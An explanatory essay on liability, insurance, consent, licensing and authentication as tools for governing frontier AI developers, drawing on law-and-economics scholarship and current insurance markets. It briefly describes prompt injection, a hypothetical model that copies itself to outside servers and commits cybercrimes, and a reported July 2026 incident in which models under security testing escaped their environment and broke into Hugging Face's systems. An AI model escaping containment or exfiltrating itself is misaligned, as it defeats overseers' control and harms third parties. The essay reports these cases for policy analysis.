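# Insurance, consent, licensing and authentication as tools for governing advanced AI

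## Why developers may take too much risk, and how the law can respond

Insurance, consent, licensing and authentication are four legal tools that could help to govern advanced artificial intelligence. Insurance pools and prices the losses that AI systems cause. Consent gives people a say over what companies do with their data. A licence is permission from a public authority to develop, release or use a system. Authentication means checking a claim about who or what is acting, on whose behalf, or where a piece of content came from. All four are far older than AI. Motorists carry insurance, patients consent to operations, drug companies wait for approval and banks check passports. People disagree about whether any of these tools is needed, whether one would be enough, and how well they would work on frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest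 current capability.

The case for using these tools starts from an ordinary problem of incentives. Suppose a delivery firm runs a van, and a mechanic will maintain its brakes for $1,000 a year. Without maintenance, there is a 3 per cent chance each year that the van will hit a pedestrian and do $100,000 of harm. With maintenance, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Counting everyone's losses, skipping maintenance costs $3,000 a year on average. Doing it costs $2,000, half for the mechanic and half for the accidents that still happen, so it is worth doing. But if the pedestrian bears the harm, the firm would pay $1,000 for maintenance and get nothing in return, so it has a reason to skip it even if nobody there is malicious.

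Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders in this way an externality. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, describes AI in these terms, since developers and their customers take most of the gains from more capable systems while most of the risk falls on third parties who had no choice. The problem is milder when the victims are customers. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that buyers who fully understand a product's dangers will pay less for a risky one, which already gives the seller a reason to be careful. A hospital whose computers fail because a stranger misused an AI model never bought the model, so it cannot influence the developer in this way.

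### Making the injurer pay

One remedy is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever its van injures someone, however careful the firm was. Under negligence-based liability, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers due. Either rule gives the firm a reason to check the brakes. A strictly liable firm expects to pay $3,000 without the checks and $2,000 with them, including their $1,000 cost. If courts treat the checks as due care, a firm under the negligence rule compares $3,000 with only the $1,000 cost of the checks, since it owes the pedestrian nothing once it has done them. Shavell generalizes this result. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, and both rules lead a firm to choose it, provided that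 the firm can pay and that courts set due care correctly.

The rules differ in how much of the risky activity firms undertake. Suppose a second van would earn the firm $1,500 a year before any of these costs. Even with good brakes, it would add $2,000 a year in care and expected injuries, so it is better off the road. Under strict liability, the firm would bear the full $2,000 and would not run the van. Under negligence, it would run the van, because it would pay only $1,000 for checks and would not be liable for injuries. Shavell mentions research and development as one kind of behaviour that courts would find difficult to include in a standard of care, which matters a good deal for AI. A court can ask whether a developer tested a model properly before release, but it would find it much harder to treat the decision to train so capable a model as a question of care. Negligence is nevertheless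 the usual rule, and courts mostly keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

All this assumes that the firm can pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied judgment-proof parties, which cannot pay all the damages they might owe and so have no financial reason to care about losses beyond their assets. If the van firm owns only $30,000, it expects to pay $900 a year for accidents without the checks, which is less than the checks cost. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely. The distortion is smaller under the negligence rule, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability altogether, whereas under strict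 liability care only makes a payment less likely.

Insurance can supply the missing money, but it can also create moral hazard, which means that the firm takes less care because someone else will bear the loss. If an insurer pays for every injured pedestrian and charges the same premium whatever the state of the brakes, the firm again has too little reason to fix them. Shavell notes that worry about moral hazard delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and that the Soviet Union did not allow it. If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, it can charge more for carelessness. Otherwise it will typically sell only partial cover, so that the firm still has something to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the possible moral hazard grows with the policy limit, the most an insurer will pay under a policy. Trout, who works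 for an AI insurance company, also regards judgment-proofness as a source of moral hazard, because a firm with few assets has a cap on its losses even without insurance.

### Asking first, paying afterwards, or forbidding the deal

Liability is one of three ways of protecting people that Calabresi and Melamed (1972) compare in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. When interests conflict, as when one person likes to make noise and a neighbour likes silence, the state has to decide whose interest prevails. Calabresi and Melamed call the right it gives the winner an entitlement. The state must then decide how to protect that entitlement.

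Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without asking, as long as they pay a sum that a court or other public body sets. Under a rule of inalienability, the state forbids the transfer, or allows it only on certain conditions, even between a willing buyer and seller. All three rules can apply to the same thing. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a private buyer, but cannot stop a government from taking the land for public use if it pays the assessed value, and cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

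Requiring consent follows the property rule. If an AI company must get a photographer's agreement before it trains a model on her pictures, she can name a price or say no. Liability backed by insurance follows the liability rule, so the company can go ahead without her agreement but must pay if harm follows. The choice between the rules matters most to someone who would not have sold at the going rate. Calabresi and Melamed admit that an official valuation can fall well short of what an owner with a sentimental attachment would have demanded. Under the liability rule, a photographer who wanted no part in AI at any price would get the market value of her pictures but could not refuse their use.

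Requiring people to get consent first can prevent even mutually beneficial deals. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land owned by 1,000 people, each of whom values their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would each pay $100 to have a park there. The park is therefore worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so a sale could leave everybody better off. It may still fall through, because each owner has a reason to hold out for a bigger share of the $2 million difference, and each citizen has a reason to pretend not to care about parks. Consent is even harder to get for accidents, because drivers would have to find the people they might one day injure and agree with them in advance on the price of an arm or a leg. Anyone who sought individual consent to the risks of AI, as opposed to the use of data, would face the same obstacle.

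Licensing fits none of the three rules exactly. The people a dangerous model might harm sell the developer nothing and have no veto, and a licence by itself brings them no compensation. An official weighs the risk on their behalf. Inalienability comes closest, because Calabresi and Melamed place preconditions on a sale under that heading, and one of their grounds for such rules is harm to outsiders. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and there are too many of them to get together and pay the owner not to sell. Requiring a model to pass certain tests before a company may offer it to a willing customer has the same rationale. But a ban on selling oneself into slavery rules out the bargain permanently, whereas a licensing authority grants permission case by case and decides each time how much risk the public will carry. This mismatch matters little, because Calabresi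 and Melamed themselves regard their categories as overlapping, and licensing can coexist with liability, as it does when a licensed driver has to compensate an injured pedestrian.

All these arrangements depend on authentication, because they require knowing who the parties are. A photographer's consent protects her only if she actually gave it and could tell which company was asking. After an accident, a court must determine who acted and who owes compensation. With an AI system, that could be the company that built the model, the customer who ran it, or someone who stole the customer's password. A licensing authority has to know that the model on sale is the one it approved.

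Larger damages can sometimes make up for poor identification. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005, a longer survey than the dictionary entry of the same title) considers injurers who are hard to trace, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. If such a firm has to pay with probability q, a court can restore its incentives by raising damages from the harm, h, to h/q. A van firm that victims trace one time in four would then owe $400,000 for a $100,000 injury. But multiplied damages are more likely to exceed what the firm owns, so the remedy is weakest against injurers who are both hard to trace and poor.

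### Liability or regulation in advance

A state that wants to reduce harm can make injurers pay after an accident, or it can set requirements beforehand, such as a licence. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer would be able to pay, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to administer.

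The case for liability is stronger when private parties understand their own activity better than officials do, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to them. A frontier developer can examine its model before anyone outside has touched it, and officials who write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology may get them wrong. But a developer may know its product well and still know less than a government about the people trying to misuse it. Courts can also lack knowledge. Under strict liability they need only observe the harm, but under the negligence rule they must also work out what due care would have been. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes proposals such as SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as leaving judges and juries to define the care that developers owe to third parties whom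 customers harm by misusing a model. Ball accepts that liability is vital to governing AI in general, but asks whether it should play a leading role, or any role, in governing frontier development. Shavell finds that when firms cannot predict the standard of care, they tend to take more care than is worthwhile in order to be safe from a mistaken verdict.

Some firms could not pay for the harm they cause, which is a reason to favour regulation, since it can bind a poor firm as well as a rich one. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI tools that give legal help, finds the judgment-proof problem particularly acute there because many of the providers are young companies with little money. The largest frontier developers have far more money and could pay for most everyday harms, but a catastrophe could cost more than they have. Weil, who wants liability at the centre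 of AI governance, concedes that some harms would be so large that nobody could enforce an award of damages. Weil proposes charging punitive damages in smaller "near miss" cases that share a cause with the feared disaster, but grants that this fails if the disaster comes without warning.

Whether the developer would be sued is perhaps the least certain of the four. Users of AI legal services often accept terms that limit the provider's liability, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, and many turned to AI because they could not afford the lawyer they would need to sue. Weil thinks a claim is unlikely where harm spreads widely or passes through many intermediaries, as when AI-written misinformation affects an election. A foreign developer may have no assets the court can reach, and governments are often immune from suit.

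Even a determined victim may be unable to prove which system caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50 per cent. If five developers' models were equally likely to have written a piece of malicious code, none of the developers pays. Shavell sets out an alternative, proportional liability, under which each would pay for a fifth of the harm. This can restore the right incentives, but only if the court can estimate the probability that each developer's model caused the harm. If the court relied on market share alone, the developer of an unusually safe model would pay too much.

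Lawsuits are expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the system uses up another dollar or more. Ball reports that about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an American scheme that pays people without a tort suit. But the costs of liability arise only when harm does, while a regulator generally has to be paid even when no harm occurs. The small number of frontier developers should limit the number of inspections, though each would require scarce expertise.

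In a working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) concluded that liability should be the main control on typical accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. That leaves open how to treat an activity whose managers know the most about it but could do more harm than they can pay for. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell models such cases formally and finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level. The regulator knows too little, and injurers discount the threat of damages because they may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Either method can work better than the other, but using both is generally best.

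## How liability insurance changes a developer's behaviour

A company that could face large damages will usually buy liability insurance. The company pays a premium each year, and the insurer agrees to pay the damages up to the policy limit. Trout cites an estimate that insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to people who win compensation for an injury. If AI follows the same pattern, the threat of a lawsuit will affect a frontier developer mostly through the premium its insurer charges and the conditions it sets.

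Liability insurance can change a developer's behaviour only if the developer could be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to a passage suggesting that insurance by itself would make AI companies take account of the harm they do to others. A company that never expects to pay for a kind of harm has no reason to insure against it. Making insurance compulsory would not help, since the insurer would not expect to pay either. For example, if a statute protected developers from every claim over customers' misuse of a model, an insurer would have no reason to charge for that risk, however dangerous the model was.

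The nearest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers companies for the cost of data breaches, extortion by hackers and similar incidents. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make this market grow. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, conclude that it has done little to make customers' computers more secure. They expect AI insurance to do similarly little to make AI safer.

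In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replied that insurers could do much better with some help from governments. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain if more developers bought cover, though he finished the research before joining and the company did not pay for it.

### Applying for cover

A developer applying for insurance describes what its models do, who uses them, what safeguards it has and what has already gone wrong. The insurer can turn down a company that looks careless. According to Trout, developers can hardly do business with large companies without general liability and cyber cover, so a refusal could be costly.

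But the companies that most need a second opinion may never apply. Overconfident people buy less insurance than they should, and Trout cites research that finds overconfidence common among founders of technology start-ups. A company that does apply can fill in the form truthfully and still mislead. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it may encrypt its data badly, or use multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides the password) but forget to switch it on for some old accounts. Similarly, a developer could truthfully report that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, even if it gives its testers only two days.

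The insurer then estimates how likely a claim is and how large it might be. This could make a developer safer if the insurer, which has money at stake, finds a danger that the developer's own staff have missed. Insurers normally start from past claims, and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how poorly that worked for cyber risk. American law made companies report breaches of personal data but few other incidents, and most kept quiet about the rest for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment. Insurers therefore covered little except data breaches at first. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so past claims were an unreliable guide to future ones.

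Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to get good data on visible AI accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars, but much less on other harms. If a hacker uses a chatbot to write malicious software, for example, the victim may never find out that AI played a part.

Trout thinks the shortage of data is a weaker objection than it sounds. No new risk has a claims history, and an AI system is much cheaper to experiment on than a nuclear power plant. An insurer can pay for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to see what it takes to make it misbehave. The results would help the insurer compare developers, but they would be less useful for predicting how often misbehaviour will lead to a claim or how large the claim will be.

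Red-teaming also takes experts, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers employ them. An insurer could hire a technology firm to do it, but brokers and clients press for quick, unobtrusive assessments, and a thorough insurer may lose the customer to a less thorough rival.

### The premium and the deductible

An insurer that can see how careful its customer is can reward care with a lower premium. If it knows that the van firm maintains its brakes, it expects to pay out $1,000 a year instead of $3,000, so it can cut the premium by $2,000, which is twice what the maintenance costs.

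Schwarcz and Wolff report that most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry rather than by its security, which they find hard to measure. A company that spends heavily on security therefore pays about the same as a careless competitor of the same size. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to fall back on similar measures, which may keep the insurers solvent but would mean that safety work does not lower a developer's premiums.

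The two sides also disagree about how well cyber insurers judged the total risk. Schwarcz and Wolff point to 2019 and 2020, when a wave of ransomware claims surprised the industry and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Trout blames the losses, which he dates to 2020 and 2021, on the COVID-19 pandemic. Insurers did well in other years. In 2017, claims took up only 32.4 per cent of premiums, although two huge attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, together cost insurers about $3 billion. The pandemic cannot explain a surge that began in 2019, but cyber insurance has been profitable over the longer run.

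Insurers can profit without making their customers safer. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, consider worries about insuring AI liability exaggerated, and predict that AI cover will develop as cyber cover did, from small beginnings into a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States. They may well be right, but an insurer can make money on careless customers if it charges them enough. Trout grants that good results for the whole market are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer. Insurers also protected their profits by excluding many catastrophes from cover.

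Trout argues that even crudely priced insurance would do some good. If the premium rises with a developer's size and the scale on which it deploys its models, expansion costs more, as it does under strict liability. That would be useful if competition is driving developers to release models too quickly and too widely, as he believes. It would do less to reduce dangers that arise before release. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A developer could build such a model without increasing its revenue, so a premium based on revenue would not change.

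A deductible is the part of each loss that the developer pays before the insurer contributes. With a deductible of $10 million, a developer still has a reason to prevent a $5 million accident, because it would pay for the whole loss itself. Some scholars object that this amounts to having no insurance on the first $10 million. Trout answers that even small deductibles can change behaviour by more than their size would suggest. But a $10 million deductible could strain a small start-up and be trivial for Google. A deductible also has no effect if the harm comes to light after the company has closed, as happened with some firms that exposed people to asbestos.

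### Conditions and monitoring

Trout's main reply to the evidence on premiums is that an insurer can refuse to sell cover without a safeguard even if it cannot work out the right discount for it. Cyber insurers already often require multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. Trout also cites fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, who encouraged people to build in brick because it burns less readily than wood, and did not need a precise estimate of each household's risk to do so.

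An insurer needs to know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers often lacked good evidence on this even for common defences, and see little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Trout replies that cyber insurers have since settled on certain requirements, including software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. That took them many years, and AI models change faster than office networks. Requiring a useless safeguard might be worse than requiring nothing if it persuades the developer that the problem has been dealt with. Insurers may prefer to exclude a risk from cover when they cannot judge it at all, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes American insurers doing this with AI instead of setting standards.

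Legal rules also affect which conditions an insurer will want. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer therefore has good reason to bring its worst customers up to the usual standard, but less reason to raise that standard, because a higher one would make its other customers easier to sue. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry might even oppose improvements. Strict liability removes this reason to oppose them, since the insurer pays for the harm whatever the usual standard is.

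A developer's safety can change a lot between annual renewals, so the insurer also has to monitor it during the year. Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let them record how they drive. In one American study that Trout cites, the drivers who accepted were already safer than average and became 30 per cent safer. Trout says cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the cloud companies that host those systems. Schwarcz and Wolff maintain that many insurers still rely on questionnaires. Both could be true, because a few large insurers write the biggest cyber policies and invest most in monitoring.

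Monitoring a frontier developer would be more intrusive. An external scan can find an unprotected server, but it cannot show what an unreleased model can do or whether managers have overruled the safety team. The insurer would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. It might also hesitate because courts can hold an insurer liable if it takes on serious safety work for a customer and does it badly. But a frontier developer would be a large enough customer to justify the effort. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

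### The claim

After an accident, the insurer investigates and decides whether to pay. It can refuse if the developer broke the terms of the policy, for instance by dropping a safeguard it had promised to keep. Fear of a refusal may make a developer follow those terms throughout the policy year. The insurer could also learn from the investigation which precautions failed, and so ask future customers better questions.

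But an insurer saves money whenever its customer avoids paying damages, and hiding evidence of carelessness can be cheaper than preventing accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff describe this problem in cyber insurance, where the insurer supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation of a breach. The lawyers sometimes do not want a record of which defences were in place, because victims could use it in court. As a result, insurers cannot always tell from their own claims which defences work. Trout accepts this criticism and adds that lawyers have sometimes prevented outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company.

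Both sides want governments to make AI companies disclose more, and both welcome SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards. Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California's first data breach law, and Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on the belief that insurers would collect the data themselves. They would now prioritise rules that apply before harm occurs, including compulsory audits and tests, although they admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems as insurers.

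Trout would also make liability for AI catastrophes strict, so that hiding evidence of carelessness would no longer help the defendant. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over that period, so insurers' efforts do not explain the whole decline.

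### When insurance does more good than harm

Insurers can therefore make a developer safer at every step, but each step can also fail. Trout's article of December 2025 offers a way to add up the effects. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. Once insured, it takes less care, which is known as moral hazard, and the chance rises to 5 per cent. If the insurer's conditions and inspections then reduce the chance to 3 per cent, insurance has lowered the risk by one percentage point overall. Trout calls this net reduction a net regulatory effect. If the insurer reduces the chance only to 4.5 per cent, the public would have been safer without the policy.

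Insurance could not improve the behaviour of a developer that already took the right amount of care, and moral hazard could make it worse. Trout therefore first looks for reasons developers might take too little care without insurance, then asks whether an insurer could counter them. He finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Customers already press developers to fix everyday faults, such as a chatbot that keeps inventing facts, but developers gain few sales by preventing a disaster that has never happened and would mostly harm people who aren't their customers.

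One reason developers take too little care is that their safety research also helps their competitors. Trout compares this to fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gets only part of the benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. Similarly, three car insurers with about 80 per cent of the market support an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Developers also share a reputation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident could hurt developers that had done nothing wrong. Each developer wants the others to be careful but saves money by taking less care itself.

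Studies of pollution give this conclusion some support. According to Trout's review, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes leads firms to pollute more, whereas insurance against rare, severe pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to reduce it. But insurers can learn a lot from past tank leaks, and they have no such record for frontier models. Some of the most feared AI disasters would also involve a criminal deliberately using a model, and Trout acknowledges that insurers have a harder time reducing losses from crime than from accidents.

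The finding concerns what insurers could achieve, but Trout does not expect them to offer enough cover for AI catastrophes by default, or developers to buy it. Trout therefore favours a carefully designed legal requirement to insure.

### Accidents larger than the developer

The best-known reason a developer takes too little care is that it is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On average, the precaution saves society $5 billion. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the developer only 0.5 per cent of $50 billion, or $250 million, and the developer declines to spend the $1 billion.

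Insurance with a perfectly accurate premium would close only part of this gap. Suppose the developer adds $20 billion of cover to its own assets, about the most that Trout thinks a single company can buy. The premium would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. Taking the precaution would then save the developer $350 million, still far less than the precaution costs. For the price of insurance alone to make the precaution worth its cost, the developer's assets and cover would have to total $200 billion, so it would need $150 billion of insurance.

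The developer also has little selfish reason to buy this policy, because a $1 trillion accident would bankrupt it anyway and the insurer's $20 billion would go to the victims. Neither company would have a financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

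A condition of cover might make the developer take the precaution even though the premium would not. If the law required the developer to insure, and the insurer refused to sell cover without the precaution, the developer would have to spend the $1 billion. The insurer might not insist on it, since the precaution reduces its own expected losses by only $100 million. Trout thinks it might insist anyway, because insurers work hard to prevent losses big enough to ruin them. Solvency rules add to the pressure. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence.

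Trout had thought judgment-proofness was the main problem with AI developers' incentives, but concluded to his surprise that it was not. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could survive a $20 billion bill. He thought many start-ups could not, although his figures date from 2025 and the largest start-ups have become much larger since. But the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can cover, and the worst accidents could cost far more. None of these companies could pay for a $1 trillion accident from its net assets.

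To show that other motives matter more, Trout gives the example of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who he thinks would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This weakens the case for relying on premiums, since executives who would not be swayed by a $20 billion reserve may not care much about a $200 million premium either. It fits better with his view that insurers can also refuse cover, demand safeguards and pay for research.

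### Paying twice for the same injury

Under strict liability, an insurer would gain less from hiding evidence, but somebody would have to pay for the extra insurance. Many legal scholars want companies that sell AI to be strictly liable because they think victims will usually be unable to prove that anyone was careless, given how hard it is to see how an AI system reaches its decisions. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this reasoning leaves out the insurance that victims already have.

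Suppose a surgical robot injures a patient, who needs $50,000 of further treatment. Her health insurer covers the bill. If the robot's maker is strictly liable, its insurer must also be ready to pay the same $50,000. Patients as a group then pay for cover twice, through their health premiums and through the price of robotic surgery. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make AI products safer. Patients would still be worse off if they valued the extra safety at less than the cost of the extra insurance.

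The size of the loss would depend on whether the health insurer can reclaim its money from the maker's insurer. If it can, health premiums should fall, and the only waste is what the two insurers spend on lawyers and administration. The objection is also strongest for ordinary injuries. Trout finds that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes, so strict liability for those would duplicate much less existing insurance.

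In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue gives a reason to involve the maker's insurer even in ordinary cases. Health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so their customers have no financial reason to avoid such products or ask for safer ones. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI systems, without proof of fault. A surgical robot that hurt more patients would then become more expensive, giving hospitals a reason to choose another. For this to work, the maker or its insurer has to find out which robots are more dangerous. They could probably learn this from a few years of claims, but they would learn little from claims about a frontier model that has not yet caused a serious accident.

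## What insurers cover and exclude today

Insurers did not have AI in mind when they wrote most of the policies that now cover AI losses. For instance, a clinic's liability policy may cover negligent injury to patients without specifying whether a doctor or a chatbot gave the bad advice. Because the wording doesn't exclude AI, the insurer may well have to pay. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). By the end of 2026 many American insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, while a few specialists sold separate AI cover in fairly small amounts.

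### Silent cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as placing orders or changing software, with little supervision. The estimate is necessarily rough because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), led the work and gains if people see silent cover as dangerous. The 37 co-authors also include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of the co-authors endorse every claim.

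An insurer with silent exposure has charged nothing for it and may not know which customers it comes from. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues infer that underwriters are probably too relaxed about AI risk. They may be right, but the surveys asked different people about somewhat different things.

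Customers are also uncertain about what their policies cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped from their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that security chiefs were afterwards advised to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by an agent acting on its own, and the company might not find out until it makes a claim.

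### Exclusions and the meaning of "arising out of"

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional AI exclusions that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content such as text, images or code.

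Suppose an engineer at a ladder company asks a chatbot how thick a bracket should be. She checks and approves the answer, and the factory makes the ladder. The bracket snaps, and an injured customer sues for $2 million. The insurer refuses to pay, arguing that the injury arose out of generative AI because the bracket would have been thicker without the chatbot's advice. The company replies that the injury arose out of the engineer's decision, or out of a bad weld that would have failed however thick the bracket was.

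American courts have often required only a loose causal link for one thing to "arise out of" another, which would help the insurer. But they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that one applies. The outcome could depend heavily on whether anyone kept a record of the engineer's chat. The insurer's case would be far weaker if the company had used the chatbot only to write the ladder's advertisement.

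W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a ladder company sued by a customer over an accident could lose its cover because the customer's lawyer mentioned a chatbot, even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the accident. The lawyer would have a good reason not to mention it, since an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. But if both sides prefer to keep AI out of the lawsuit, insurers will find it even harder to learn how often AI causes harm.

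More than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Approval does not mean insurers are using the exclusions. AIG, for example, secured the option but has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start adopting the exclusions soon. In July, ISO's parent company confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

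A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, shows how eight kinds of business insurance policy treat 14 kinds of AI risk. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap, because each kind of policy is meant to cover only certain losses, and a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Some of the AI risks, however, have no cover under any of the eight.

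CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is that nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance. The argument probably fits a hospital that wants to buy a surgical robot, but an office can start drafting letters with a chatbot without proof of insurance. Trout and colleagues see exclusions as a healthy correction, because exclusions remove a risk that insurers never priced and make it clear to customers what is covered. But they worry that an insurer that stops covering AI also stops learning about it.

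### Specialist policies

A company whose ordinary policy excludes AI can try to buy separate cover. Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system is less accurate than the insurer and customer agreed it should be. Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's insurers, offers up to $25 million of cover for invented answers, other errors and regulatory violations. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer.

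These limits would be enough for most of the individual losses reported so far. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy. But the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives, which would have exhausted an Armilla policy if the policy covered such fraud. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries.

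The cover can also be hard to get for companies that use someone else's model. AXA XL sells an AI addition to its cyber policy, but only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS points out that this leaves out users of services such as ChatGPT, who may need cover most. An insurer can ask a company that controls its own model for details of the training data and tests, which a company that only rents access to a model cannot supply.

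To get cover from AIUC, customers must be certified against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of agents, and outside evaluators test their systems every quarter. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million and that its co-founder Rune Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030. The cyber insurance market is more than two decades old and is worth less than a tenth of that.

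Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC both certifies and insures agents. This could make its certificates more trustworthy. A certifier that only collects fees is tempted to pass everybody, but having to pay for accidents gives it a reason to be strict. AIUC works with partner insurers, however, so the strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself.

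### Cover for the frontier developers

Frontier developers have more cover than this, but they face larger claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged it, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity (the money insurers are willing to put at risk) for the companies that provide frontier models.

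Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October in preparation for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company said its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" AI incidents could cause, and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to cover it. Companies going public have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, though it is better evidence that Anthropic has been unable to insure fully against one.

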